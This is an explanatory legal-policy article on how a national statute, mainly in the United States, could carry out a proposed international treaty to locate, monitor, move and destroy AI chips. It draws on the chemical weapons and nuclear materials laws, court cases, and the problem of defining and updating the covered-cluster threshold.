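# Drafting National Laws to Carry Out a Treaty on Consolidating and Destroying AI Chips

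## What a chip treaty would ask of governments, and why it needs a domestic statute

AI chips are specialised processors that companies and laboratories use, often by the thousand, to train and run artificial intelligence models. Because the chips are expensive and few firms can make them, several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would limit AI by controlling the chips. Under such a treaty, each government would promise to find the AI chips on its territory and bring them under monitoring. A strict version might also require it to destroy some of them. Because companies, universities and other private owners hold most of the chips, the government would need power over other people's property. In most democracies that power has to come from an implementing statute, a domestic law that turns treaty obligations into duties binding on people and companies.

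No government has signed a chip treaty, and no legislature has passed a statute to carry one out. The most detailed public text is a model treaty ("the draft agreement") from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. Its fifteen articles, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), are meant to stop anyone from building an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only the draft agreement would gather chips into monitored facilities.

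### The duties in Article V

Under Article V, each government must ensure that every covered cluster in its jurisdiction is in a facility it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, an international inspectorate the agreement would create. A covered cluster is a set of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares that quantity to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so adding a third in the same building would create a covered cluster.

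The figure of 16 follows from the draft's limits on training. A training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and one of more than 10²² would need approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. An owner below the threshold could therefore exceed the lower limit without approval, but would have to train for years to exceed the upper one.

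Each government has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate, inventory and consolidate its covered clusters. Consolidation means bringing them under monitoring in declared facilities, either by converting the existing site or by moving the chips. Within that period, the government must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and network connections, with serial numbers where they exist. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Splitting a cluster into smaller lots to get under the threshold counts as evasion.

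After that, the government must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of the chips, domestic or international, and wait for the Technical Body to approve it. An American firm that wanted to move a rack of servers from Ohio to Texas would depend on a body whose decisions the United States and China can each veto. The draft does, however, set a presumption of approval for transfers within and between member countries. Foreign inspectors could watch the move.

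Article V's rules on destruction cover broken, surplus and retired hardware, and do not require anyone to destroy a working chip. The hardware they cover counts as functional until the Technical Body certifies that it has been destroyed. Owners may not scrap such chips unsupervised or sell the parts without permission, because somebody might repair them. Scher and colleagues also consider decommissioning the existing chips and the factories that make them, and reason that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose monitoring because it lets people keep using today's AI models. Negotiators could choose differently, so a statute that provided only for monitoring and moving chips might prove too narrow.

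The draft also lets owners keep legal title to their chips. A large data centre can stay in place and in private hands once it has seals, cameras and inspectors. Owners of small clusters would have to send their chips to someone else's building and use them remotely, which the draft compares to ordinary cloud computing. Appendix D gives a timetable by size.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | What happens to the chips |
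|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Usually stay, in a converted facility |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | No general rule; they move if the site cannot be secured |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Move to a monitored facility |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Move to a monitored facility |

The last row conflicts with Article V, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, however small. One way to reconcile the two is to treat 120 days as the deadline for owners who come forward and the rest of the two years as time to find those who do not. The draft does not include this distinction, and a legislature would have to choose a deadline because an owner facing a penalty is entitled to know the date.

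Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown holders. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of all the chips in specific facilities, although it was looking only for large facilities. Satellites can reliably detect sites with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. To find the chips of small holders, governments would therefore rely heavily on owners' reports and sales records, and the law has to require both.

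### Why the treaty would not bind owners by itself

US ratification alone would probably not require an owner to obey Article V, even though the Constitution calls treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land". The main reason to think so is *Medellín v. Texas*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008. In 2004 the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States broke a treaty on consular rights by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners promptly that they could contact their consulate, and it required American courts to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused in the case of José Medellín, a prisoner on death row, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three.

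The majority accepted that the ruling bound the United States under international law. But it held that American courts can enforce a treaty only if Congress passes a statute to implement it or if the treaty is "self-executing", meaning that its makers intended it to operate as domestic law without one. It also held that a presidential memorandum could not substitute for the statute. Texas executed Medellín that August, leaving the United States in breach of an obligation that nobody in the case disputed.

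Wording mattered a good deal to the majority. Under the United Nations Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and Chief Justice Roberts read this as a promise of future political action, noting the absence of "shall" or "must". The draft agreement has since dropped "shall" from the start of Article V. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book companion website If Anyone Builds It, had "Each Party shall ensure"; the November 2025 text has "Each Party ensures". The change probably makes little difference, because both versions place the duty on states and neither imposes any duty on chip owners.

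Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Medellín*, thought such clues in the wording were a poor guide to whether a treaty needs a statute, and he listed many treaties that courts had enforced without one. Carrying out Article V would still require a statute even if negotiators declared it self-executing. Only Congress can appropriate money, so a treaty alone could not provide the money for the chips or the inspectors. The prevailing view among courts and scholars is that only a statute can create a federal crime. Article V also does not name a domestic agency to receive an owner's report, set a penalty for a false report or name a court to hear the owner's objections.

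A US president would need authority from an existing statute to carry out the treaty by executive order. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The United Kingdom is stricter than the United States, since no treaty can change private rights there without an Act of Parliament. In Germany, the federal parliament must pass a statute approving any treaty that concerns matters of federal legislation.

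The 120 days run from the agreement's entry into force, whether or not a legislature has acted. A government that ratified first and then began drafting could easily use up the whole period before any owner had a legal duty to report chips. It is safer to pass the statute first, with its duties set to begin when the agreement takes effect.

The draft leaves the domestic statute for others to write and gives little guidance on what it should contain. Scher and colleagues cite the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as a precedent for restricting private industry, and they suggest that consolidation "might run through" the government's power to take private property with compensation. The team had said in the If Anyone Builds It version that it was "not well-versed in international law".

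### One owner's path through the statute

A hypothetical case makes the relevant legal terms easier to follow. Suppose a biotechnology firm in Boston owns three eight-chip H100 servers, worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices, and keeps them in one room. The firm has 24 H100-equivalents and therefore a covered cluster.

An agency has to write the rules before the firm has to report anything. The usual American procedure is notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses before adopting it. That commonly takes longer than 120 days. The finished rule would require the firm to file a declaration listing its chips, their locations and their serial numbers. The firm might also receive a standstill order, which would ban it from using, selling or moving the declared chips until inspectors have seen or collected them. If the firm turned the inspectors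 away, they could ask a judge for an administrative warrant. This permits a regulatory inspection without evidence of a crime, provided that the agency chose its target by neutral criteria, such as inspecting every owner of a certain size.

Next the agency tells the firm to send its servers to a monitored data centre, and the firm goes to court. What it asks for makes a great difference to the treaty. It might seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, and in particular a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. If a judge grants one, the servers stay in Boston, perhaps for a year or more. Or the firm might argue that the order amounts to a taking, meaning that the government has acquired or destroyed private property and must pay just compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The suit for that money is a Tucker Act claim, and the firm would bring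 it against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. Such a case can go on for years without holding up the treaty at all, because the chips are already in the monitored facility. (Whether an owner who keeps title and remote access has suffered a taking is less clear than it would be if the government had crushed the chips.)

Congress can influence which of these suits the firm brings, and where. An exclusive-review clause requires owners to bring all challenges in one named court, usually by a deadline, which prevents them from filing in district courts around the country. If the firm had hidden a fourth server in a warehouse, the government could use civil forfeiture, a suit against the property itself, to take title to that server without convicting anyone.

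### Where things stand in December 2026

Nothing now in force in the United States would put that firm on notice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six large companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but their promises give the government no authority over anyone else's chips.

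The most far-reaching bill before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of September 2026, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled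 Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Critics have objected to the bill's definitions. Under the sponsors' summary, a system is superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Including systems that only match human performance puts the threshold much closer to existing models. In the magazine Reason, Del Schlangen argued in November 2026 that the bill reaches even further. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, then, the bill would outlaw systems already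 in use, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

The objection is strong. The sponsors could answer that they mean to halt the most advanced systems anyway, but the summary describes only a pause on development, which is much narrower than a ban on possession. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" confined to recursive self-improvement, AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill would depend even more on a term that, as Reason points out, S. 5493 uses once and never defines. A chip statute would be easier to apply, because inspectors can count servers and read serial numbers, whereas experts would disagree in court about what a model has the capacity to do.

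The only hardware measure in the sponsors' summary is export controls, which it lists among the means of preventing superintelligence abroad. The summary mentions no duty to declare, move or surrender chips at home. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), a separate Sanders bill from March, deals more directly with physical infrastructure and would impose a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. The moratorium would cover future construction, whereas Article V starts with the chips that owners already have.

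## The model statutes: chemical weapons and nuclear materials

Two bodies of American law come close to what a chip treaty would need. One carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens civilian factories to international inspectors. The other governs plutonium and enriched uranium, which the federal government once owned. The chemical law is the better guide to making companies report and admit inspectors, while the nuclear law is more useful on taking property from private owners.

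### What the 1998 Act does

The Convention has to cover private industry because many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary commercial goods. Phosgene, used as a poison gas in the First World War, is also used to make plastics. The Convention lists such chemicals in three schedules. Governments must report plants that handle more than set quantities of them and admit inspectors from the treaty's oversight body, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Congress imposed the corresponding duties on American companies in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which has six titles.

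| Title | Job |
|---|---|
| I. General provisions | Makes the State Department the "National Authority" that deals with the OPCW; lets owners sue over a taking or other injury |
| II. Penalties | Makes it a crime to produce, own or use a chemical weapon |
| III. Inspections | Admits OPCW inspectors, with the owner's consent or a warrant |
| IV. Reports | Requires companies to keep records and file reports; protects their trade secrets |
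| V. Enforcement | Punishes owners who block inspectors or fail to report; lets courts order them to comply |
| VI. Miscellaneous | Lets enforcement continue against a bankrupt owner; restricts chemical and biological tests on people |

A chip statute could follow most of this outline, including the bankruptcy clause. A bankruptcy filing ordinarily halts most attempts to take or control the debtor's property, but under the 1998 Act regulators can proceed anyway. The same exception would be useful for chips, because a computing company that had borrowed against its chips might well file for bankruptcy once a treaty restricted their use.

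Congress also added limits that are not in the Convention. The President may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for Congress, Bowman (2001) reported critics' objections that the Convention has no provision for refusing an inspection and that other governments would copy the exception even if no president used it. An implementing statute can therefore put a country in breach of the treaty. Members of Congress would probably want the President to have the same power to refuse inspections of chips in military and intelligence data centres.

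### 1,066 days to the first declarations

The United States signed the Convention in January 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. American chemical companies did not have to file their first declarations until almost three years later.

| Date | Step | Days after the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 1997 | Convention takes effect | 0 |
| 23 May 1997 | Senate passes the implementing bill | 24 |
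| 23 June 1998 | President Clinton vetoes the package containing it | 420 |
| 21 October 1998 | The 1998 Act becomes law | 540 |
| 25 June 1999 | Executive order assigns the rule-writing | 787 |
| 21 July 1999 | Commerce Department proposes rules | 813 |
| 30 December 1999 | Rules take effect | 975 |
| 30 March 2000 | First company declarations fall due | 1,066 |

If the draft agreement's 120-day limit had applied to the Convention, the deadline would have been 27 August 1997, before the House of Representatives had voted on the implementing bill.

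The bill's contents caused little of the delay. The Senate passed it unanimously, but the House attached it to a bill imposing sanctions on foreign companies that helped Iran's missile programme, and Clinton vetoed the package because of the sanctions. In his message to Congress, *Veto of H.R. 2709* (1998), he objected to the pairing and asked for the chemical weapons bill on its own. Four months later, Congress enacted it as part of a huge spending act, and according to Bowman the language was the same as in the version the Senate had passed.

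Until then the government could declare its own depots and former weapons plants, but it could not require private factories to provide the information it needed. The Arms Control Association, in *Clinton Vetoes Bill With CWC Provision* (1998), called this "technical noncompliance". The administration could perhaps have carried out some provisions by executive order, but Bowman notes that the criminal bans and warrant procedures needed a statute.

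After the Act passed, Clinton took another 247 days to choose which agencies would write the rules, a choice Congress had left to the President. The Act called for reporting rules to be issued "expeditiously" but set no deadline. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration published its proposed *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) in July and took comments for 30 days. It issued the rules 162 days after proposing them, and companies then had 91 days to file.

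Even if Congress and the President had finished their work before the Convention took effect, the steps from proposed rule to first declarations would have taken 253 days, more than twice the 120 days the draft agreement allows for the whole process. An agency could meet that limit only by writing its rules beforehand or by using a faster procedure.

Chip rules might be simpler to write because they would cover far fewer products. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that its rules covered at least 25,000 chemicals, and it gave up on listing them individually. But chip rules would also draw far more objections. Only 18 respondents commented on the chemical proposal, whereas technology companies would stand to lose control of hardware worth billions. An agency that dismissed their objections would risk losing in court.

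Because the United States was late, the OPCW had to move some of the industry inspections it had planned there for 1999 to other countries, which the Arms Control Association says caused resentment among other members. The Convention survived this. Bowman counted 28 other members that had also failed to file full declarations. Similar delays might do more damage to a chip treaty, since its members would be watching one another for a secret lead in AI. If the United States had not reported any private chips after two years, China would have little reason to go on consolidating its own.

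### No duty to hand over lawful goods

A more basic weakness of the 1998 Act as a model is that it does not require anyone to give up lawfully held commercial property. Under the Act, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity consistent with that use. A plastics manufacturer with tonnes of phosgene therefore reports it, admits inspectors and goes on using it. The Act does provide for forfeiture, but from people convicted of a chemical weapons crime, and a peaceful purpose is a defence.

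Article V of the draft agreement applies regardless of what the chips are used for. The Boston biotechnology firm with 24 H100s would have to send its servers away even if everyone agreed that it used them only to design medicines. Nothing in the 1998 Act would help the government force the firm to do this.

The U.S. military destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile under a separate law, but this does not fill the gap either, because the government already owned the weapons and did not have to compel or pay private owners.

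### Government ownership of nuclear material, 1946 to 1964

Congress went much further in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Section 5 made all fissionable material in the United States, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. This included any material produced later. Lawyers call this a vesting clause because the statute itself transfers title, without a seizure or an order to the owner. The Act provided for just compensation to anyone who lost title. Sixty days after it took effect, possessing the material without the Commission's permission became a crime.

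Congress also kept disputes over price from delaying transfers. The Commission set the material's value. An owner who rejected that figure received half of it and could sue for the rest while the government kept the material.

A vesting clause would appeal to a government with 120 days to act because it is fast. The Commission did not have to write a rule before title passed, and owners received no individual orders to challenge. They could still have challenged the statute itself, so a vesting clause would reduce the number of lawsuits but not prevent them all.

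The clause is a weaker precedent for chips than it looks, though, because almost all the fissionable material in the country in 1946 had come from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. The government was mostly declaring itself the owner of material it already had. With chips, it would be buying out private owners across an industry. A million H100s at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each would cost about $31 billion.

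Vesting would also take title, which the draft agreement leaves with the owners. The Atomic Energy Commission could let a laboratory keep its plutonium while the government held title, whereas the Boston firm would keep title to its servers but lose possession of them. Copying section 5 would make the government pay for ownership that the treaty does not require. Vesting would make more sense if negotiators decided to destroy working chips, since the owners would then lose the chips entirely anyway.

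Section 8 of the 1946 Act is less famous but may be more useful. It said that any provision that conflicted with a later treaty would lapse automatically. Governments were then debating international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, and Congress did not want its statute to obstruct an agreement. No such treaty followed. A chip statute passed before ratification could include a similar clause, so that a late change in the treaty would not force Congress to legislate again. The clause would need careful limits so that owners could tell which duties still applied.

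In 1954 Congress replaced the Act with a new one that let private companies run reactors under licence. The government kept title to the fuel, which the new law called "special nuclear material". On 26 August 1964 Congress repealed the ownership clause and gave up the title that rested on it, according to statutory notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. Since then, private companies have owned such material and the federal government has controlled it through licences. This is good evidence that a government can control dangerous goods without owning them.

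### Recapture and nuclear safeguards

Section 108 of the 1954 Act also lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now issues the licences, order the "recapture" of special nuclear material and enter a plant to get it. The government must pay just compensation for any damage this causes. But the Commission can use this power only when Congress has declared war or a national emergency. A declaration by the president alone would not be enough, and neither would ratification of a treaty.

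Section 186 is easier to invoke. Once the Commission revokes a licence, it may retake the material immediately. If it finds a case to be of "extreme importance" to national defence or public safety, the U.S. Code lets it retake the material before the usual administrative procedures. A chip agency would want a similar power if it learned that an owner was about to ship a cluster abroad.

Section 186 is hard to apply to chips because it covers licensees, who had to accept the Commission's terms to hold the material. Chip owners bought their hardware on an open market, and most have never needed a licence to keep it, so Congress would first have to require one. It could automatically grant a temporary licence to every owner who files a declaration, with the recapture power among its conditions. Owners might reply that the government cannot cure a taking by making the loss a condition of a licence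 they never wanted. They would have a much stronger argument than a company that chose to enter the nuclear business.

Governments also use licences to meet many of their duties under international inspection agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, a system known as safeguards. The United States, which has nuclear weapons, accepts safeguards voluntarily under an agreement in force since 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, in Part 75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, pass the duties under that agreement on to companies. Operators of the sites that the IAEA selects must describe how their plants are designed, keep accounts of their nuclear material, report changes in stock and let the inspectors in.

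In 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol, which extends reporting to businesses such as makers of enrichment equipment, even if they hold no nuclear material. Congress passed a statute to carry out the Protocol in December 2006. Like the 1998 Act, the statute requires reports, protects trade secrets, and provides for warrants when an owner refuses entry.

This time the government passed the statute, in 2006, and wrote the regulations before it brought the protocol into force on 6 January 2009, so it never owed the IAEA declarations that it had no power to collect. But more than ten years had passed since signature, and a treaty meant to stop a fast-moving technology could not wait that long. The drafters of a chip statute would need to follow the same order but finish in months, which probably means preparing the bill and the rules while diplomats are still negotiating.

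### Which clauses would work for chips

The 1998 Act could supply most of the reporting and inspection clauses. Counting chips should be easier than nuclear accounting, because nuclear operators have to measure their material and explain small discrepancies. The nuclear statutes could supply clauses that set a fixed date after which unauthorised possession is a crime, provide part payment while the price is in dispute, and allow recapture before a hearing.

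Other clauses would do harm if Congress copied them. A test based on the owner's purpose would exempt nearly every owner, since hardly anyone buys chips to build a catastrophic AI. The 1998 Act blocks warrants for routine inspections of less sensitive chemical plants once 20 have taken place nationwide in a calendar year. If the chip threshold were low enough to cover university clusters, inspectors could reach that limit in a few weeks.

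Congress would have to draft the central duty without a model, because neither body of law requires the lawful owner of commercial goods to send them to someone else's building while keeping title and using them remotely. Nor does either one freeze the goods in the meantime. Companies subject to the 1998 Act can keep selling chemicals to lawful customers between a report and an inspection. The 1946 Act's bans on possession, transfer and export took effect only after sixty days. That delay mattered little because the government already held nearly all the plutonium, but an owner of AI servers could put them on a plane in an afternoon.

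The 1998 Act also has no counterpart to the Coalition Technical Body's power to approve or refuse transfers. OPCW inspectors can visit an American plant and report what they find, but the company does not need the OPCW's approval to ship its chemicals to another country. Congress would have to decide whether an American official must enforce the Technical Body's refusal or may overrule it and put the United States in breach of the treaty.

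## Defining the covered hardware and updating the definition

Only owners of a covered cluster would have to report their chips or give them up, so the definition of "covered cluster" determines who could break the law. The draft agreement has a usable definition, but it was written for governments, and several of its phrases would cause problems in a statute that binds individuals.

### Counting chips

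The formula starts with each chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure taken from US export controls. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Multiplying by length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. A set of chips is a covered cluster if its combined TPP exceeds 253,184, the total for 16 H100s.

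Since April 2026, the definition has also included a memory test. A set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s, qualifies however slow the chips are. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that without this test, somebody could scatter thousands of chips across small sites, each below the speed limit, and train one model over the internet. In MIRI's simulation, which extrapolates from smaller experiments, the memory test nearly doubled the cost of such an operation and required five times as many sites. The test clearly affects some chips, such as Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market that has 96 gigabytes of memory. Fourteen H20s exceed the memory limit, but it would take 107 to exceed the speed limit.

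An inspector also has to know which chips to add together. Under the draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no connection outside a data centre is that fast.

Some of this wording is too loose for a criminal statute. The text sets the memory limit at "16 H100-equivalents", although an H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, and gives the figure in gigabytes only later. The published versions also round differently. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, for a limit of 15,840 trillion, while Scher and colleagues use 989, for a limit of 15,824 trillion. Nvidia's own figure is 989.4, which puts two standard servers, with 16 H100s in total, at 15,830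 trillion. That is under the first limit but over the second, so rounding could decide whether the servers break the law.

### Hard cases

The draft lists Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack holding 72 chips, as an example, so it is an easy case. The rack has the capacity of about 180 H100s, and any seven of its chips would exceed the limit. A more awkward case is an ordinary server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. It has the capacity of about 18 H100s, which puts it over the limit, even though two standard servers from the previous H100 generation are allowed.

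The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes, such as gaming cards, if someone could effectively repurpose it. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, so 48 of them in one building would make a covered cluster. Because the definition ignores ownership, an apartment block where 48 tenants each owned a computer with one of these cards would qualify, and no tenant would have any way of knowing. US export controls distinguish AI chips from others partly by whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centres, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a similar exclusion for consumer hardware. But people do train models on gaming cards, so it would be safer to exempt the cards only until somebody links them to work together.

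The networking test has a similar problem. Because the draft adds up bandwidth across all the machines, 26 home computers with one-gigabit connections might exceed 25 gigabits. At a university with a fast campus network, every department's chips might together count as one cluster, with nobody clearly responsible for reporting it. A statute should apply the test to the connection between each pair of sites and name the person who must report.

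Companies could also divide their chips among affiliates. Suppose the Boston biotechnology firm set up subsidiaries in two different suburbs and sent each a server. If the servers never worked together and the connections were slow, no covered cluster would remain. Article V's ban on such splitting binds only governments. Congress could count all chips under common control as one cluster, though this would also cover a hospital chain with one server in each of three cities. Banking law has a narrower rule, which makes it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold. A chip statute could use common control to decide who must report, and punish only splitting meant to evade the limit.

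Broken chips count until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, so a laboratory with 16 working H100s and a broken one in storage has a covered cluster. The rule is harsh, but without it an owner could reduce a cluster's counted size by declaring chips broken. The statute would have to state this rule explicitly, since few owners would guess it.

### *Bond* and the danger of copying a treaty

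A legislature in a hurry might copy the draft's definitions word for word. Congress did much the same in the 1998 Act, which follows the Convention in defining a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Federal prosecutors used that definition against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist. She had spread chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. The Act allows a prison term of any length, and Bond received six years.

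The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but the justices disagreed about why. Six held that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to take over the policing of ordinary local crime from the states. The other three thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct and that Congress had no power to pass such a law.

A court faced with 48 gamers might spare them in the same way, by reading "AI chips" more narrowly than the text does. The owner of a real data centre would then rely on that reading. Congress could avoid this by writing its own exemptions and stating clearly that the law covers private, local possession. It should also invoke its power over interstate commerce. The government abandoned that argument in *Bond* and relied on the treaty power alone, but the argument fits AI chips, which companies plainly buy and sell across state lines.

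### Why the limit has to move

A limit of 16 H100s is useful only while training a dangerous model on 16 H100s would take impractically long, and better training methods keep shortening that time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a common scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra computing adds, and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

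Results from the three Llama families differed so much that the uncertainty range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. Other estimates run from twofold, the low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to sixtyfold, the high end cited in Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026).

Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. For training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress might amount to only a twentyfold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. The draft's lower training limit is a million times larger than those runs, so the finding provides only limited reassurance.

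At the central rate of progress, a model that would take 16 H100s two years to train today would take them four months if training started a year from now, and about three weeks if it started in two years. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall below three H100s after one year and below half an H100, roughly one high-end gaming card, after two. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to drop from 16 to 8, but that would offset less than five months of progress. The draft's ban on much AI research should slow progress if it works, though a good deal could come before the treaty takes effect.

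The draft lets the head of the Technical Body change the limit immediately when delay would create a security risk, so a laboratory with 12 H100s might be within the limit one day and over it the next. The change lasts 30 days, after which the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve it.

### Four ways to write the number

| Technique | Time needed for a change | Main weakness |
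|---|---|---|
| Fixed number in the statute | A new Act of Congress | Goes out of date |
| Treaty annex "as amended" | None | An international body changes US law |
| Number set by an agency | Days to months, depending on procedure | Owners can challenge the agency's reasons |
| Number set by an agency after a wait for Congress | Usually at least 60 days more | Too slow for a 30-day emergency change |

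A fixed number gives owners the clearest notice. But efficiency might improve more than tenfold in 540 days, the length of the delay over the 1998 Act.

Referring to the annex "as amended" is the quickest solution but carries the most legal risk. The main case concerns the Montreal Protocol, a treaty phasing out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. Its members banned the pesticide methyl bromide except for "critical uses" and later adopted decisions limiting those uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more than the decisions permitted. The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, dismissed the case for lack of standing, then reheard it and ruled for the agency.

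The court held that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*. The court reasoned that if they were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. According to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), governments must enforce such side agreements through negotiation.

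The court in *NRDC v. EPA* read the Clean Air Act to avoid the constitutional question, so the case does not settle the matter for chips. A statute that expressly adopted future amendments would force judges to answer that question. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), in the Harvard Law Review, argues that countries sometimes need international bodies to solve shared problems and interpret their agreements. The US veto on the Executive Council would also help, since no change could last beyond 30 days without American approval. But that approval would come from the executive branch, and the first owner prosecuted under a new limit would argue that Congress never voted for the change.

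Giving the decision to a US agency is much safer. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a programme that charges telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet service. The majority applied the long-standing test that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide and limit the agency. It also accepted that a private company could calculate the figures as long as the agency made the decisions. By analogy, the Technical Body could recommend a new chip limit and an American official could adopt it.

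Congress might tell that official to lower the limit only as far as necessary to stop an unmonitored cluster from training, within two years, a model as capable as one that could be trained with 10²⁴ operations in 2025. This standard would probably satisfy the Court. Applying it would be harder, because estimates of progress range from none to fiftyfold. The agency could justify almost any limit, and an owner's lawyers could challenge whichever one it chose.

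Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. The Court added that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, in which case judges check that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. A chip statute should therefore expressly authorise the agency to define "AI chip", not leave the term vague in the hope that courts will defer.

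A waiting period would give Congress time to object, but since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Major federal rules already take effect only after 60 days, with exceptions for emergencies and national security. An emergency change to the chip limit would expire after 30 days.

### Drug scheduling as a working model

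The Controlled Substances Act has a clause for turning treaty decisions into domestic law. Under 21 U.S.C. 811(d), if certain drug treaties require the United States to control a substance, the attorney general must issue an order placing it on the most appropriate of the Act's schedules, and need not make the usual findings about abuse and medical use. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to put Epidiolex, a cannabis-based epilepsy medicine, on the least restrictive schedule without inviting public comments.

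The treaty triggers the duty, but an American official issues and publishes the order, which avoids much of the difficulty in *NRDC v. EPA*. The comparison is imperfect because a drug treaty may leave the attorney general a choice of schedules, whereas a chip treaty would supply a single number. An official with no choice looks more like someone who merely formalizes the Technical Body's decision. For psychotropic drugs, Congress dealt with this by making the domestic decision earlier in the process. The health secretary invites comments on a proposed international listing and makes a recommendation that binds the American representative in the negotiations. A chip agency could do the same before the United States voted to extend an emergency change.

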